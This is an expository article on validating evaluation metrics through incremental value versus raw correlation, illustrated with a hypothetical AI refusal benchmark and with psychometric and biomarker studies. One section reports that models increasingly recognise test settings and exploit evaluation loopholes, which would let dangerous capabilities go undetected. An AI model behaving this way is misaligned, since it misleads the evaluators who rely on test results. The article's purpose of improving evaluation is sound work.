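# Incremental value and raw association in the validation of evaluation metrics

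## Why a correlation is not enough to validate a metric

An evaluation metric is a score used to estimate something harder to measure. Doctors use a blood test to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. AI developers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, to estimate how a language model will behave once the public is using it. Validating a metric means gathering evidence that such estimates are sound, and a common form of evidence is a correlation between the metric and the outcome. But a metric can have a real, even strong, correlation with the outcome and still be of no use to an evaluator who already has easier-to-collect measurements containing the same information. Psychologists call the improvement in prediction that a measure adds to existing data its incremental validity, and a correlation alone does not test it.

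In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests 60 language models on a refusal benchmark, scoring each by the share of 500 harmful requests it refuses. Reviewers have also used records of real customers using these models to work out how rarely each model complied with harmful requests. The benchmark scores and deployment results correlate at 0.60, but newer and more capable models do better on both. The evaluator could have looked up each model's release date and results on ordinary capability tests in an afternoon, and she might have predicted the deployment results just as well from those, without running the benchmark.

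### The basic terms

Here the benchmark score is the metric (S). The deployment record is the target (Y), the outcome she wants to learn about from the metric, and someone has to measure it separately. Release date and general capability are baseline covariates (B), which are measurements that an evaluator already has or must rule out as the explanation for the correlation. She measures capability with a capability composite, a single number that combines several capability benchmarks. She should declare the baseline before she tests the metric, because otherwise she can pick whichever baseline makes the metric look best.

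The unit of analysis is what counts as one case. Sixty models each answering 500 requests produce 30,000 graded responses, but the question here is about differences between models, so the sample size is 60. The effective sample size is smaller if a third of the models come from one developer and share most of their training.

Explained variance (R²) is the share of the variation in the target that a predictor accounts for. With a single predictor and a straight-line fit, it equals the squared correlation, so the benchmark's correlation of 0.60 with the deployment record gives an R² of 0.36. Suppose the capability composite correlates with the deployment record at 0.70 and with the benchmark at 0.80. Capability alone then has an R² of 0.49, and adding the benchmark raises it to 0.494, a gain of less than half a percentage point (the formulas are in the next section). If the benchmark's correlation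 with capability were 0.50 instead, with everything else unchanged, the two together would reach 0.57, a gain of eight points. The benchmark's correlation with the deployment record is 0.60 in both cases, so that correlation alone can't show how much the benchmark adds to capability.

R² suits a target on a continuous scale. For a yes-or-no target, evaluators often use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the reviewers label 10 of the 60 models unsafe. Pairing each unsafe model with each of the 50 others makes 500 pairs, and a risk score that ranks the unsafe model higher in 400 of them has an AUC of 0.80. Guessing gives about 0.50. The AUC depends only on ranking, whereas the log score depends on the predicted probabilities themselves. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a predictor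 gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. For an event that occurs, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22, 0.5 scores −0.69, and 0.01 scores −4.61.

An evaluator can compute any of these figures in-sample, on the same models she used to fit her predictor, or out-of-sample, on models she left out of the fitting. In-sample figures tend to be too high because the fit adapts to chance patterns in the sample. Adding a variable to an ordinary regression never lowers its in-sample R². In the example, with 60 models, adding a column of random numbers alongside the capability composite would raise R² by almost 0.9 percentage points on average, about twice what the refusal benchmark contributed.

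### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists met these difficulties long before anyone scored a language model, and the vocabulary is largely theirs. Four of their terms matter here.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | In the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The metric predicts the outcome of interest | Benchmark scores correlate with deployment records |
| Convergent | Independent measures of the same property agree with the metric | High scorers also refuse when human testers write their own harmful requests |
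| Discriminant | The metric does not correlate too highly with measures of other properties | Ranking models by refusal differs from ranking them by capability |
| Incremental | The metric improves prediction beyond what other data allow | Scores improve a forecast that already uses capability and release date |

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) is the classic treatment of the second and third. It points out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests it should differ from. Its standard example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike had examined in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. Three of the social-intelligence subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and each correlated more highly with the mental-alertness subtest of the same type (0.31 for memory, 0.48 for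 comprehension, 0.47 for vocabulary). Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data wholly failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension. The worry about the refusal benchmark is the same, with safety in place of social intelligence and general capability in place of mental alertness.

They also warned about shared method. Every score reflects both the trait of interest and the procedure used to measure it. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of honesty correlated at 0.12 with a word-association measure of honesty. Most of the correlation between the two ratings seems to have come from the shared rating method. An evaluator who uses one language model to grade both the benchmark answers and the deployment logs runs the same risk. The framework is still used and revised. *Throwing Out the Bathwater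 but Keeping the Baby*, for example, extends its comparisons to latent variables, each of which a statistical model infers from several indicators.

Discriminant and incremental validity are easy to confuse because a high correlation with capability counts against both, but a metric can have either one without the other. A column of random numbers is distinct from capability but predicts nothing. A benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.80 can still improve prediction. If the refusal benchmark had correlated with the deployment record at 0.75 instead of 0.60, it would have raised R² from 0.49 to 0.59 with the same overlap with capability. A correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is therefore a reason to run the incremental test, but it cannot replace that test.

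### Where the incremental question came from

In the 1950s, clinical psychologists spent many hours giving patients long batteries of tests, and some of their colleagues began to ask how useful this was. Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, observed that the answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people in a given clinic who have the condition. His example is a test sign that picks out 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, when 10% of all patients are psychotic. In 1,000 such patients, the sign misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 who are not, for a total of 150 errors. A clinician who skips the test and diagnoses nobody as psychotic makes only 100 errors. Using the sign therefore makes the diagnoses worse, even though its AUC is 0.85 (counting ties as half).

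Meehl's example treats both kinds of error as equally serious, an assumption he states and shows how to relax. It also concerns classification, where the clinician has to commit to a label. The sign does carry information beyond the base rate, because a positive result raises the probability of psychosis from 10% to about 39% and a negative one lowers it to about 2%. A forecaster who used those probabilities would improve the average log score from −0.33 to −0.22. Under Meehl's assumptions, however, the sign has no decision value, meaning that it improves predictions without improving the choices people make.

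Meehl knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients in eight years without a single suicide, and he doubted that scoring suicide indicators there was a good use of skilled staff time. He also proposed the name "Barnum effect" for personality descriptions that seem accurate because they fit nearly everyone. For example, a report that a psychiatric patient has trouble relating emotionally to others will usually be correct even if no test was given.

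The requirement got its name, incremental validity, a few years later. Hunsley and Meyer's 2003 review, *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credits Lee Sechrest with first setting out the concept in 1963. Sechrest held that a test for applied use should improve not only on chance but at least on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and preferably on simpler and cheaper tests too. Meehl had already gone further in 1959, asking whether the gain in prediction leads to services that benefit the person being assessed.

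Hunsley and Meyer give a numerical example of how much a raw association can overstate what a test adds. Test A accounts for 15% of the variance in some outcome, test B for 20%, and the two together for 24%. Someone who already has A therefore gains only 9 percentage points from B, because A already accounts for 55% of the variance that B explains on its own. Whether that gain justifies using B depends on what B costs. They add that any validity result depends on the sample and the outcome, and that an incremental result also depends on which other measures entered the prediction first. A claim that a test has incremental validity is therefore incomplete unless it names those measures.

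For decades psychologists praised the idea more than they used it. A review by Howard Garb in 1984 found only 32 studies that met its criteria. Some of the results were disappointing. For example, giving clinicians the videotape of an interview as well as the transcript did not improve the validity of their judgments. Personnel selection did better. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported that tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance at 0.51, and that adding a sample of actual work raises the combined correlation to 0.63. Hunsley and Meyer attribute the difference between the fields to incentives and clarity, since employers know what they want to predict and bear the consequences when they get it wrong.

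Medical researchers ask the same question about new biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a biological state, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood. Tripathy and Patel (2026), in *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, reviewed markers that might predict heart attacks, deaths and similar events after a procedure to reopen narrowed coronary arteries. They separate three claims that the literature tends to mix: that a marker is associated with the outcome, that it improves prediction beyond established risk factors, and that measuring it improves treatment. The 42 studies they reviewed covered 42 markers, 38 of which appeared in only one study. Almost all the evidence concerned the first claim, and no study had randomised patients according to a biomarker result.

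The review also gives an example of how far an in-sample figure can fall. A model that combined two blood markers with diabetes and hypertension had a C-index of 0.768 on the data used to develop it, but only 0.633 on patients from outside that data. The C-index is similar to the AUC but applies to events that occur over time, and 0.5 again means guessing, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

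### Safety scores as evidence about behaviour elsewhere

Developers and regulators use a refusal score as evidence of how a model behaves outside the test, and there are reasons to doubt that evidence that are unrelated to correlation coefficients. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. Scores on the refusal benchmark may therefore rise while the deployment records stay the same. If the ability to recognise a test grows with general capability, as seems likely, the benchmark will increasingly measure general capability.

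The invented benchmark is also ordinary in its design. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. They object that researchers conflate measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes, and note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. This is a fair complaint about criterion validity, and collecting deployment records would partly address it. The evaluator in the example collected those records and found a correlation of 0.60, but she still does not know whether the benchmark was worth running.

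This difficulty is probably common in language model evaluation, because many measured properties of models improve together. Developers improve knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and refusal from one release to the next, often in the same round of training, and any two quantities that rise with each release will correlate across a sample of old and new models. *Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer who reports a better refusal score may therefore only be reporting that the new model is more capable. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a benchmark as invalid because it tracks capability. If greater capability really does make models comply less often with harmful requests, the benchmark does measure something about safety, but it adds nothing to what the evaluator already knew.

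## Raw association, adjusted association and incremental value defined

An evaluator who reports that a refusal benchmark predicts behaviour in deployment could be making any of three claims. Raw association means that models with higher scores have better deployment records. Adjusted association means that, among equally capable models in her sample, those with higher scores have better records. Incremental value means that someone who already knows how capable a new model is can forecast its record more accurately after also seeing its benchmark score.

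Raw association involves only the metric and the target, so a scatter plot can show it. Adjusted association also accounts for the baseline covariates, but it still describes the cases at hand. Incremental value concerns predictions for unseen cases. It depends on a conditional association because, as Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) point out in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, a new predictor can add information only if it is associated with the outcome after accounting for the existing predictors. But that association may be too weak to help much, and in a small sample the evaluator may estimate it so badly that adding the metric worsens her forecasts of new cases.

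The definitions are easiest to follow if we assume she knows the true correlations across the whole population of models. The formulas below then give the gain that the best straight-line predictor would achieve on unseen models. If she instead uses correlations from a sample of 60 models, the formulas give the in-sample gain, which tends to be higher than the gain on unseen models.

### The formulas for one baseline covariate

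With one baseline covariate and linear predictors, the raw association, adjusted association and incremental value depend only on three correlations: r_SY between metric and target, r_SB between metric and baseline, and r_BY between baseline and target.

The partial correlation is the correlation between the metric and the target after the evaluator has removed from each the part that the baseline predicts. To compute it, she fits a straight line that predicts benchmark scores from capability, and keeps the residuals, the amounts by which each model scores above or below the line. She does the same for the deployment records and then correlates the two sets of residuals. A positive result means that models that refuse more than their capability would suggest also behave better in deployment than their capability would suggest. She can get the same number directly from the three correlations:

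r_SY|B = (r_SY − r_SB × r_BY) / √[(1 − r_SB²)(1 − r_BY²)]

The gain in explained variance, ΔR², is the R² of a predictor that uses both the baseline and the metric, minus the R² of one that uses the baseline alone:

ΔR² = (r_SY − r_SB × r_BY)² / (1 − r_SB²)

The product r_SB × r_BY is the correlation the metric would have with the target if their shared relation to the baseline were the only link between them. Subtracting it from r_SY gives the surplus. In the refusal example, the product is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, so only 0.04 of the raw correlation of 0.60 is surplus. The denominator, 1 − r_SB², is the share of the metric's variance that the baseline does not account for, here 0.36. Dividing the squared surplus by this share puts it on the scale of the part of the metric that is new. The result is 0.0016 / 0.36, or about 0.004, the gain of less than half a percentage point mentioned earlier.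 The partial correlation is 0.09.

The two formulas have the same numerator but measure different things. Marsman, Waldorp and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian estimation of explained variance in ANOVA designs*, give the general definitions for any number of covariates. ΔR² is the squared semipartial correlation, the proportion of the target's total variance that only the new predictor explains. Dividing ΔR² by 1 − r_BY², the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained, gives the squared partial correlation. A gain of 10 percentage points is therefore an eighth of the unexplained variance if the baseline R² is 0.20, but half of it if the baseline R² is 0.80. A paper that reports only the partial correlation can make a small overall gain look large if the baseline was already good.

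Adjustment can also reverse the direction of an association. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) discusses a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Overall, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet open surgery had the higher success rate for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. An evaluator comparing two safety training methods could run into the same problem if developers use one of them mainly on their most capable models.

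### Three cases

The raw correlation reveals very little about the gain, as three invented sets of correlations show.

| Case | r_SY | r_SB | r_BY | R², baseline alone | R², baseline and metric | ΔR² | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| (c) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.43 |

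In case (a) the metric has a correlation of 0.60 with the target, but the product of the other two correlations, 0.75 × 0.80, is also 0.60, so there is no surplus. The best straight-line predictor gives the metric a weight of zero. In case (b) the raw correlation is the same, but the metric overlaps less with the baseline and the baseline predicts the target less well. The product is therefore only 0.30, and the metric adds 12 percentage points of explained variance.

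Case (c) is surprising because the metric is uncorrelated with the target yet adds as much as in case (b). Suppose the target is how rarely a deployed model makes factual errors, and the baseline is its score on a multiple-choice exam. The exam score depends partly on knowledge and partly on skill at guessing from the wording of the answer options. The new metric measures only that guessing skill, by showing each model the options without the questions. Guessing skill is unrelated to errors in deployment, so the metric alone does not predict the target, but an evaluator can use it to correct the exam score for guessing.

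If each variable has a variance of 1, the exam score is 0.6 times the target, plus 0.5 times the guessing skill, plus unrelated noise. Subtracting 0.5 times the metric removes a quarter of the exam score's variance, all of it unrelated to the target. The target's share of the variance therefore rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / 0.75, or 0.48. The best predictor of the target is 0.8 × B − 0.4 × S, which gives the metric a negative weight.

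Statisticians call this suppression, and the metric in case (c) is a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so including a patient's age in a model makes it easier to tell whether a reading is unusual. In the extreme case, the baseline equals the target minus the metric, so adding the metric recovers the target exactly. If the target and the metric are independent and have equal variance, adding the metric raises R² from 0.50 to 1, even though the metric is uncorrelated with the target.

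Haufe and colleagues focus mainly on what people conclude from such models. They report that many popular methods for explaining a model's predictions, including Shapley values and LIME, assign importance to suppressors. A user may then believe that a feature is related to the outcome when it only removes noise from another feature. Similarly, a safety benchmark that improves a baseline forecast has incremental value relative to that baseline, but it might not measure anything about safety. In the earlier table's terms, it can have incremental validity without criterion validity.

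Nickerson and Brown supply a set of examples in which the raw correlation and the gain move in opposite directions. In each, one predictor correlates with the outcome at 0.44 and with a second predictor at 0.60. If the first predictor is the baseline and the second is the metric, the formula gives these gains:

| Metric's raw correlation with the target | ΔR² | Weight on the metric |
|---|---|---|
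| 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.042 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 0.109 | −0.41 |
| −0.20 | 0.336 | −0.73 |

The metric with the largest raw correlation adds the least. Nickerson and Brown call the first row redundancy, where both predictors' weights have the same signs as their raw correlations but are smaller. They regard redundancy as the most common situation in regression, and it is also the natural first guess for safety benchmarks, because they overlap with capability composites. The other rows are kinds of suppression. It is less clear how often suppression occurs, although Haufe and colleagues hold that suppressors are widespread in real data.

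When both raw correlations are positive and the baseline has the larger one, the boundary between redundancy and suppression is where r_SB equals r_SY / r_BY. Case (a) lies exactly on it, since 0.60 / 0.80 is 0.75. For the refusal benchmark, the boundary is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86, and its overlap with capability is a little lower, at 0.80. If the overlap were 0.95, the gain would be larger, at about four percentage points, but the weight on the refusal score would be negative. Among equally capable models, a higher refusal score would predict a worse deployment record. An evaluator who tested only whether ΔR² was above zero would miss this, so she should also report the sign of the weight.

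### Information that a straight line misses

Correlations describe straight-line relationships. A more general definition of the gain uses the log score and allows any relationship at all. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every outcome given the baseline, p(Y | B), and also the true probability given both the baseline and the metric, p(Y | B, S). Her expected log score with the baseline alone is −H(Y | B), where H(Y | B) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the target that remains once she knows the baseline. With the metric as well, her expected score is −H(Y | B, S). The gain is the difference:

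E[log p(Y | B, S)] − E[log p(Y | B)] = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, S) = I(Y; S | B)

The last expression is the conditional mutual information between target and metric given the baseline. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the metric and the target are independent among cases with the same baseline. *On Experiments* (2025) briefly derives the version without a baseline, where the reduction in expected log loss equals the ordinary mutual information I(Y; S), the general counterpart of the raw correlation.

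A mathematical argument supports measuring the gain in this way. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, considered arbitrary loss functions and required that the measured benefit of extra information not increase when the outcome is recoded in a way that preserves everything the information reveals about it. They proved that, for an outcome with three or more possible values, only conditional mutual information (or a constant multiple of it) meets this requirement. With just two possible values, many other measures also meet it, including the improvement in the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast. Many safety targets are yes-or-no, and for those the log score is a reasonable choice, but this argument does not require it.

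If the target, metric and baseline are jointly normal, the general measure depends only on the partial correlation: I(Y; S | B) = −½ ln(1 − r_SY|B²). Cases (b) and (c) both give 0.10 in natural-log units, or 0.15 bits (one bit is ln 2, about 0.69). Case (a) gives zero. If the variables are not jointly normal, the metric can add information to the baseline even when the partial correlation is zero.

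The standard example is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a monitor records whether an AI agent deleted any files (S), the task description states whether the user wanted files deleted (B), and the target is whether the user complains (Y). Users complain exactly when the agent deletes files they wanted to keep or keeps files they wanted deleted, so Y = S XOR B. Users want files deleted in half of the tasks, and the agent deletes files half the time whether or not they want it to.

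An evaluator who looks only at the monitor's record finds complaints in half of the cases with a deletion and half of those without. The raw correlation and the mutual information I(Y; S) are both zero. The task description alone is also uninformative, so her best forecast is 0.5 every time, with a log score of −0.69. With both, she can predict every complaint with certainty, and her log score is 0. The monitor's record adds one bit (0.69 nats) to the task description, the most possible for a yes-or-no target.

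A linear regression on S and B misses all of it. The three correlations are zero, so ΔR² is zero, and a logistic regression with the same two inputs does no better. If the evaluator adds the product S × B as a third input, a linear model predicts Y perfectly, because Y = S + B − 2 × S × B. This example is unusually tidy, but the problem is realistic, because whether an action is harmful often depends on the instructions. A monitor's output may be useless until an evaluator combines it with the instructions in the right way.

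### Usable information

Conditional mutual information assumes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and can exploit any pattern, however complicated. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this ideal forecaster with one who may use only a stated set of predictors, called a predictive family and written V. The family might contain all linear models, for example, or all neural networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains about Y given some input X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve with that input. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

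I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require that the forecaster be able to ignore the input, for example by setting its weight to zero. This ensures that extra input never makes the best available forecast worse, so usable information is never negative.

If the family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains linear predictors whose errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the target. ΔR² and conditional mutual information are therefore the same kind of gain, measured for two families of predictors. In the XOR example, the monitor adds no usable information for linear models in S and B, but adds one bit for a family that can represent their interaction.

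Computation can therefore create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains the same information as the original text because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In practice, though, readers can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses this theory to test datasets, describes the more ordinary case in which a feature contains no new information but makes existing information easier to use.

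Many evaluation metrics are features of this kind. A model judge, for example, rates a transcript from the transcript alone. If the baseline is the full transcript and the forecaster can compute anything from it, a judge that always gives the same transcript the same rating adds exactly zero. If the forecaster can only count keywords in the transcript, the rating might add a lot. The increment therefore depends on the class of predictors as well as the baseline, and anyone who reports an increment should name both.

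A class that is too simple misses real relationships, while a very flexible one tends to fit chance patterns in the sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, and it is looser for more complex classes. With 60 models, an evaluator using a flexible class is unlikely to detect a subtle relationship.

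Usable information is also an average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the pointwise version, which gives a value for each case. A negative value means the predictor would have done better on that case without the input. A benchmark that improves forecasts on average may therefore worsen the forecast for a particular model.

### Adding a metric to the baseline or comparing the two

Researchers often argue for a new metric by showing that it predicts the target better than an existing one. This comparison can give the wrong answer about incremental value because it doesn't test whether adding the metric to the baseline improves prediction. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, worked out the difference for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a neural network's internal activations.

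Their main example is predicting a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The baseline is a fixed vector for each word, regardless of the surrounding sentence. It does well because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a model's activations encoded the part of speech only where the word alone does not determine it, a probe on those activations would score worse than the baseline, because ambiguous words are rare. A researcher who compared the two scores would conclude that the activations contain less information about parts of speech than the baseline, even though they contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

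Hewitt and colleagues call the side-by-side comparison baselined probing and propose conditional probing instead. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline together with the activations. She trains another on the baseline together with a vector of zeros, so that the two probes have the same form. The difference in their performance, if she measures it by log score, estimates the conditional usable information:

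I_V(S → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, S)

Baselined probing estimates I_V(S → Y) − I_V(B → Y), which subtracts the baseline's information about Y from the metric's, whether or not the two overlap.

The three invented cases show how much the side-by-side difference and the conditional gain can differ. In case (a), the metric explains 36% of the variance and the baseline 64%, so the metric explains 28 percentage points less and adds nothing to the baseline. In case (b), both explain 36%, yet the metric adds 12 points. In case (c), the metric explains 36 points less than the baseline but still adds 12. When the true relationships are known, the conditional gain is always at least as large as the side-by-side difference, because a predictor that has both inputs can ignore the baseline. A metric that explains more variance than the baseline therefore always adds something, while one that explains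 less may or may not.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to real networks, and the choice of method changed some conclusions. In ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors, they found 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second using baselined probing, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 using conditional probing. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word vectors already contained. In RoBERTa, a larger model with twelve such layers, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part absent from the word vectors persisted much deeper. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the pattern in RoBERTa for named entities or sentiment.

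One of the ELMo results appears to break the rule that the conditional gain is never smaller than the baselined gain. For sentiment in the first layer, the conditional gain is 0.17 bits and the baselined gain is 0.18 bits. A discrepancy of this size is not surprising, because the rule holds for the best predictor in a class, and researchers have only predictors trained on limited data.

### A clear association with a modest gain

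An adjusted association does not establish how much a new variable improves prediction. Rector and Anand (2010), in *Research Needed to Support Clinical Use of Biomarkers as Prognostic Indicators*, illustrated this with 3,551 heart-failure patients from a large drug trial, of whom 9.3% died within a year. They first predicted those deaths from routine clinical variables such as age, blood pressure and kidney function, then added two blood markers, BNP (a hormone the heart releases under strain) and troponin T (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases).

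Both markers were clearly associated with death after adjustment for the clinical variables. The odds ratio was 1.4 for BNP and 1.7 for troponin, with P < .0001 for each. Rector and Anand used the natural logarithm of each concentration, so the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of death multiply when the concentration rises 2.7-fold.

Adding the two markers raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.73, or about five more correctly ranked pairs in every hundred. The improvement was highly significant and not trivial in size, although Rector and Anand measured it on the same patients they had used to fit the models. Other markers with significant associations have raised the AUC much less. Vickers and colleagues cite interleukin-6, an inflammation marker that raised the AUC for coronary heart disease from 0.773 to 0.783, and body mass index, which raised the AUC for high-grade prostate cancer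 from 0.718 to 0.725.

Even the gain in the heart-failure data looks small when judged for a specific purpose. Rector and Anand supposed that researchers wanted to select patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within a year. Of the patients selected with the clinical variables alone, 16.6% died, compared with 18.0% of those selected with the markers added. The difference was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval included relative improvements of up to 30%.

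Little changed because the markers moved almost as many patients in the wrong direction as in the right one. They moved 687 patients across the 10% line, 362 in the right direction (42 who later died moved up and 320 survivors moved down) and 325 in the wrong one. The net improvement was 37 patients, about 1% of the sample. The AUC cannot settle whether that is worth the price of two blood tests, which is a question of decision value.

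Odds ratios of this size correspond to modest differences in risk. A quarter of the patients had BNP levels below 45 and a quarter had levels above 254. The odds of death are about 1.8 times as high at the upper value as at the lower. If the risk is 9% at the lower value, it is about 15% at the upper, so even a patient with the higher level will most likely survive the year. The distributions of risk among those who die and those who live still overlap heavily.

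The tiny P-values mainly reflect the number of patients. A P-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no association, and with enough cases even a very weak association can produce a small one. In a sample of 3,551 with one baseline covariate, a partial correlation of 0.05 would have a P-value of about .003 but account for only 0.25% of the variance the covariate leaves unexplained. The refusal benchmark's partial correlation of 0.09 is larger, but with 60 models it would be far from significant.

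A non-significant change in AUC does not prove that a marker adds nothing. Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients and compared a regression test of the new marker with a widely used test for the difference between two AUCs, running both on the data used to fit the models. When the marker was useless, the AUC test gave a false positive in at most 0.6% of runs instead of the intended 5%, which made it far too conservative. In one setup with a modestly useful marker, the regression test detected it in 60% of runs and the AUC test in 12%. Vickers and colleagues recommend testing the marker once, in the regression, and then using the AUC on independent or cross-validated data to describe how much it helps.

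## Choosing the target and the baseline covariates

Whether a metric adds anything depends on what the evaluator wants to predict, what information she already has, and which cases she is considering. In the running example, adding the refusal benchmark to a capability composite raises explained variance by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose that instead of the composite she has only the models' release dates, which correlate with the deployment record at 0.40 and with the benchmark at 0.45. The same formula then gives a gain of 22 points. Both figures are correct, so a claim that the benchmark "adds predictive value" means little unless she specifies the target, the baseline and the population.

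### The target and the population

A target needs an outcome, a way of observing it and a denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to show what goes wrong without them. Companies testing such cars in California reported their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stopped and a human took over. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so a low disengagement rate might only reflect easy roads. Federal crash reports contain no measure of exposure, so a company that drives more miles can report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

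Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" that names the capability, the outcome, the exposure, the domain, the process that generated the data and the comparator. They did not test this proposal, but deployment records of language models have the same weakness. If one model serves schools and another serves security researchers, the second will receive more harmful requests, so a count of its harmful answers will partly reflect who its customers are. Dividing by the number of harmful requests helps, although security researchers may also be better at disguising theirs.

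The population needs the same care because only released models have deployment records. If developers hold back models with poor refusal scores, the evaluator's sample will contain few low-scoring models, and the benchmark will probably correlate less with deployment records than it would among all candidate models, which are the ones she has to decide about.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI define their population unusually precisely. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies was their forecast of the rate after release. They excluded business customers, API use, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so their results concern ordinary chat. When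 they instead started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Operational and explanatory baselines

Evaluators choose baseline covariates for two purposes. An operational baseline contains the measurements a decision-maker will already have when she decides. Testing a metric against it shows whether the metric is worth collecting. An explanatory baseline contains variables that might otherwise explain the correlation between metric and target, such as general capability, which could help a model do well on both. Testing against this baseline helps show whether the metric reflects the property it is supposed to measure.

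A metric can pass the explanatory test and fail the operational one. In the version of the example where the refusal benchmark correlates with capability at only 0.50, it adds eight points to capability, so capability can't fully explain the benchmark's correlation with the deployment record. Now suppose the evaluator also has the deployment record of each model's previous version, which correlates with the new record at 0.85 and with the benchmark at 0.70. The product of these correlations is 0.595, almost equal to the benchmark's raw correlation of 0.60, so the benchmark adds almost nothing to the old record. The benchmark may well measure a real difference in how developers train their models, but the old record already reflects that difference, so the evaluator doesn't need to measure it again.

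The reverse happens in the version where the benchmark correlates with capability at 0.80. For a buyer who knows only the release dates, the benchmark adds 22 points and is well worth running. But it adds almost nothing to a prediction that already includes capability, so she would be wrong to treat a high score as evidence of good safety training.

*The usefulness of D-dimer as a predictive marker for mortality* measured D-dimer, a protein fragment that appears in the blood when clots break down, in patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in Italy. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, anticoagulant treatment and the delay before admission, patients in the three higher quarters of D-dimer levels died at 4.0, 5.4 and 4.5 times the rate of those in the lowest quarter. Those covariates therefore do not explain the association away. But adding D-dimer to a model with only age, sex and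 other illnesses left the C-index at 0.83. Death rates hardly differ among the three higher quarters, so D-dimer mainly sets apart one low-risk group and does little to rank everyone else.

The two analyses used different statistics as well as different covariates, so part of the contrast comes from the gap between association and prediction that Rector and Anand found in heart failure. The covariates in the adjusted analysis included anticoagulant treatment during the hospital stay, which a doctor estimating a patient's risk at admission cannot know.

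### Which covariates to include

An operational baseline may contain only what is available at the time of the decision. Complaints from the first week after release would probably predict the following month very well, but nobody has them before release. An explanatory baseline can include later measurements, provided that they represent a serious alternative explanation. The usual candidates for language models serve both purposes to different degrees:

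| Covariate | Rival explanation | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Capable models do better on the benchmark and in deployment | Yes |
| Model size | Larger models follow instructions of every kind more reliably | Often not, because many developers keep it secret |
| Release date | Refusal scores and deployment safeguards both improve over time | Yes |
| Developer | Some developers also filter harmful requests before the model receives them | Yes |
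| Response length | Judges give higher ratings to longer answers | For test answers only |
| Cost | Longer agent runs cost more and have more chances to go wrong | For test runs only |

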